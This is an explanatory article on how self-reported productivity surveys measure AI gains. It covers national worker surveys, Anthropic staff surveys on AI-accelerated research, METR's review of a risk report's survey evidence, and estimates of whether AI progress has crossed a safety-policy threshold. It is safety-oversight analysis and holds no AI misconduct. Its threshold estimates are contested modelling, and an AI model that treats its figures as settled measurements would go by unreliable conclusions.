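| What workers do | True saving, 2024 | True saving, 2026 | Increase in points | Increase in per cent |
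|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report accurately | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.6 | 38% |
| Report double the true saving in both years | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.3 | 38% |
| Add 0.5 points to the national figure in both years | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.6 | 55% |
| Add two points to each user's own saving in both years | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 | 37% |
| Overstate by half in 2024 and twofold in 2026 | 1.07% | 1.10% | 0.03 | 3% |

If workers overstate their gains by a constant proportion, the percentage increase in the reported gain is right, but the increase in percentage points is too big. Forecasters usually need the points, because they add those to economic growth. If the national figure is instead too high by a constant amount, the increase in points is right and the percentage increase is wrong. So calling the bias constant doesn't help much without specifying whether the proportion or the amount is constant.

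A growing bias in workers' reports could create almost the whole trend, but it is an unlikely explanation here. The bias might grow because people forget what their work was like before AI, or because their employers expect more enthusiasm each year. However, reported savings per user were about 5.6% of hours in both periods. If workers had reported 1.5 times their true savings in the first period and twice their true savings in the second, the true saving per user would have fallen from 3.8% to 2.8% while the tools improved a great deal.

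Almost all the growth in the series comes from adoption, which workers can report fairly reliably, so the upward trend is more believable than the level. But the series contains almost no information on whether AI has become more useful to existing users.

Changes in the questionnaire can also look like growth. The St. Louis Fed revised its results for 2024 after changing the order of its questions. Comparing the original 2024 figure of 1.4% with the latest 2.2% gives an increase of 57%, instead of 38% with the revised figure.

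### Staff surveys at AI companies

AI companies also ask their own employees about productivity gains from AI, but to forecast AI progress rather than the economy. If AI is speeding up AI research, the technology could advance faster than anyone can manage safely. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of the company's progress.

Employees' estimates of their productivity gains from AI have risen quickly. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* covers a survey from August 2025. Anthropic published another survey with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a third with Claude Mythos Preview in April. The latest figure comes from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which describes informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Slack.

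| Date | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
| February 2026 | 16 employees | 2.5x on average, from 1.3x to 8x |
| March 2026 | About 130 researchers | 4x (median) |
| October 2026 | Staff voting in Slack polls | 12x on average |

The reported gain grew eightfold in 14 months, but this can't be treated as a growth rate because the people, the tools and the format changed each time. In the August 2025 survey, staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work that Claude helped with.

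### Sixteen employees and a risk report

Anthropic relied on the 16-person survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about that risk.

The survey's most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

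Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. It also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a questionnaire, though it saw no sign that Anthropic had pushed them hard.

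The survey's wording could also have led staff to make the model look less capable. The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the main question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. In national surveys, by contrast, enthusiasm probably pushes reported gains up.

METR also cited its trial, in which developers misjudged their speed, as a reason to doubt that people can answer such questions accurately. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating research.

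### What does "4x" mean?

Anthropic's 4x figure for Mythos Preview drew a different objection. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that nobody outside the company can tell what employees were estimating. They could have meant any of these:

- AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, meetings and thinking included.
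- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI does about three quarters of the work.

Working four times as fast is worth much more than having four times the staff, because a larger staff has to divide the work and coordinate. Last week's work may also include extras like the dashboard in METR's example. The post's rough guess is that Anthropic's employees were effectively working about 1.55 times as fast.

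The post converts faster staff into faster AI progress with a production function like the one for the whole economy:

speed of research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

The author assumes that research on better methods accounts for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. With computing power unchanged, staff who work four times as fast make research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. The author's own guess that staff work 1.55 times as fast gives 1.18. Overstating staff speed by a factor of 2.6 therefore overstates the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.5. That error is smaller, but it is still large enough to make a modest speed-up look close to Anthropic's threshold.

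### Counting code instead

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used a similar figure rather than self-reports to estimate how much more a researcher gets done. He stresses that the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree.

If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, his simplest model gives

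gain per researcher = (increase in code)^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The model assumes that code and other work complement each other moderately. If code were nearly useless without more of the other work, researchers would code less, and only an enormous speed-up could explain eight times as much code. If code could replace most other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up would be enough. The differences in speed-up and coding time largely offset each other, so the gain stays between 2.75 and 3.07 across most of the range he considers plausible.

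The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is about the median of what people he asks find reasonable. A β of 0.3 would give a gain of 1.9x, and a β of 0.7 would give 4.3x. So even an estimate based on code depends partly on people's impressions of how they spend their time.

AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI, by a factor of somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6. If the factor is 1.83, an eightfold increase in code shrinks to 4.4-fold after adjustment, and Kwa's more detailed model then puts the productivity gain at 1.8x to 2.1x. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. After allowing for such problems, Kwa settles on about 2.5x, compared with the 4x that staff reported. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure overstates the true productivity gain.

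### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR examined employee surveys alongside data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Much of the argument in the February risk report was based on surveys, but they had a minor role in METR's investigation. Brinsa reports that METR treated the 12x figure from the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

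The main public measurement was a combined score on many AI benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

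Outsiders can't fully check this either. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's judgement rests on more than opinions, but readers have to take much of it on trust, as they do with a survey.

Employees who feel 12 times as fast can still work at a company whose models improve only twice as fast, because a quick experiment has to wait for a training run and may not produce anything useful. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures are consistent. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If overall progress has doubled, she reasons, progress on better methods must be two to three times as fast, since bigger training runs account for the rest. She assumes that staff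 and computing power matter about equally in finding those methods, so staff must be working four to nine times as fast, the square of that speedup. She raises this to about ten, close to the reported 12, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

Under Redwood Research's formula, staff need to be only 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of progress, so an answer of 12 would be more than twice as high as it should be. If the measured acceleration could be anywhere from 1.5x to 2.8x, the corresponding staff speed could be anywhere from 2.8x to nearly 11x. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark data whether Anthropic's employees are exaggerating slightly or fourfold.

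This uncertainty matters because Anthropic was close to its threshold. Brinsa writes that in August, Anthropic publicly put its speed-up below two, while its private central estimate was just under two and one of its indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that July's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. No staff survey so far could distinguish 1.97 from 2.1. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.
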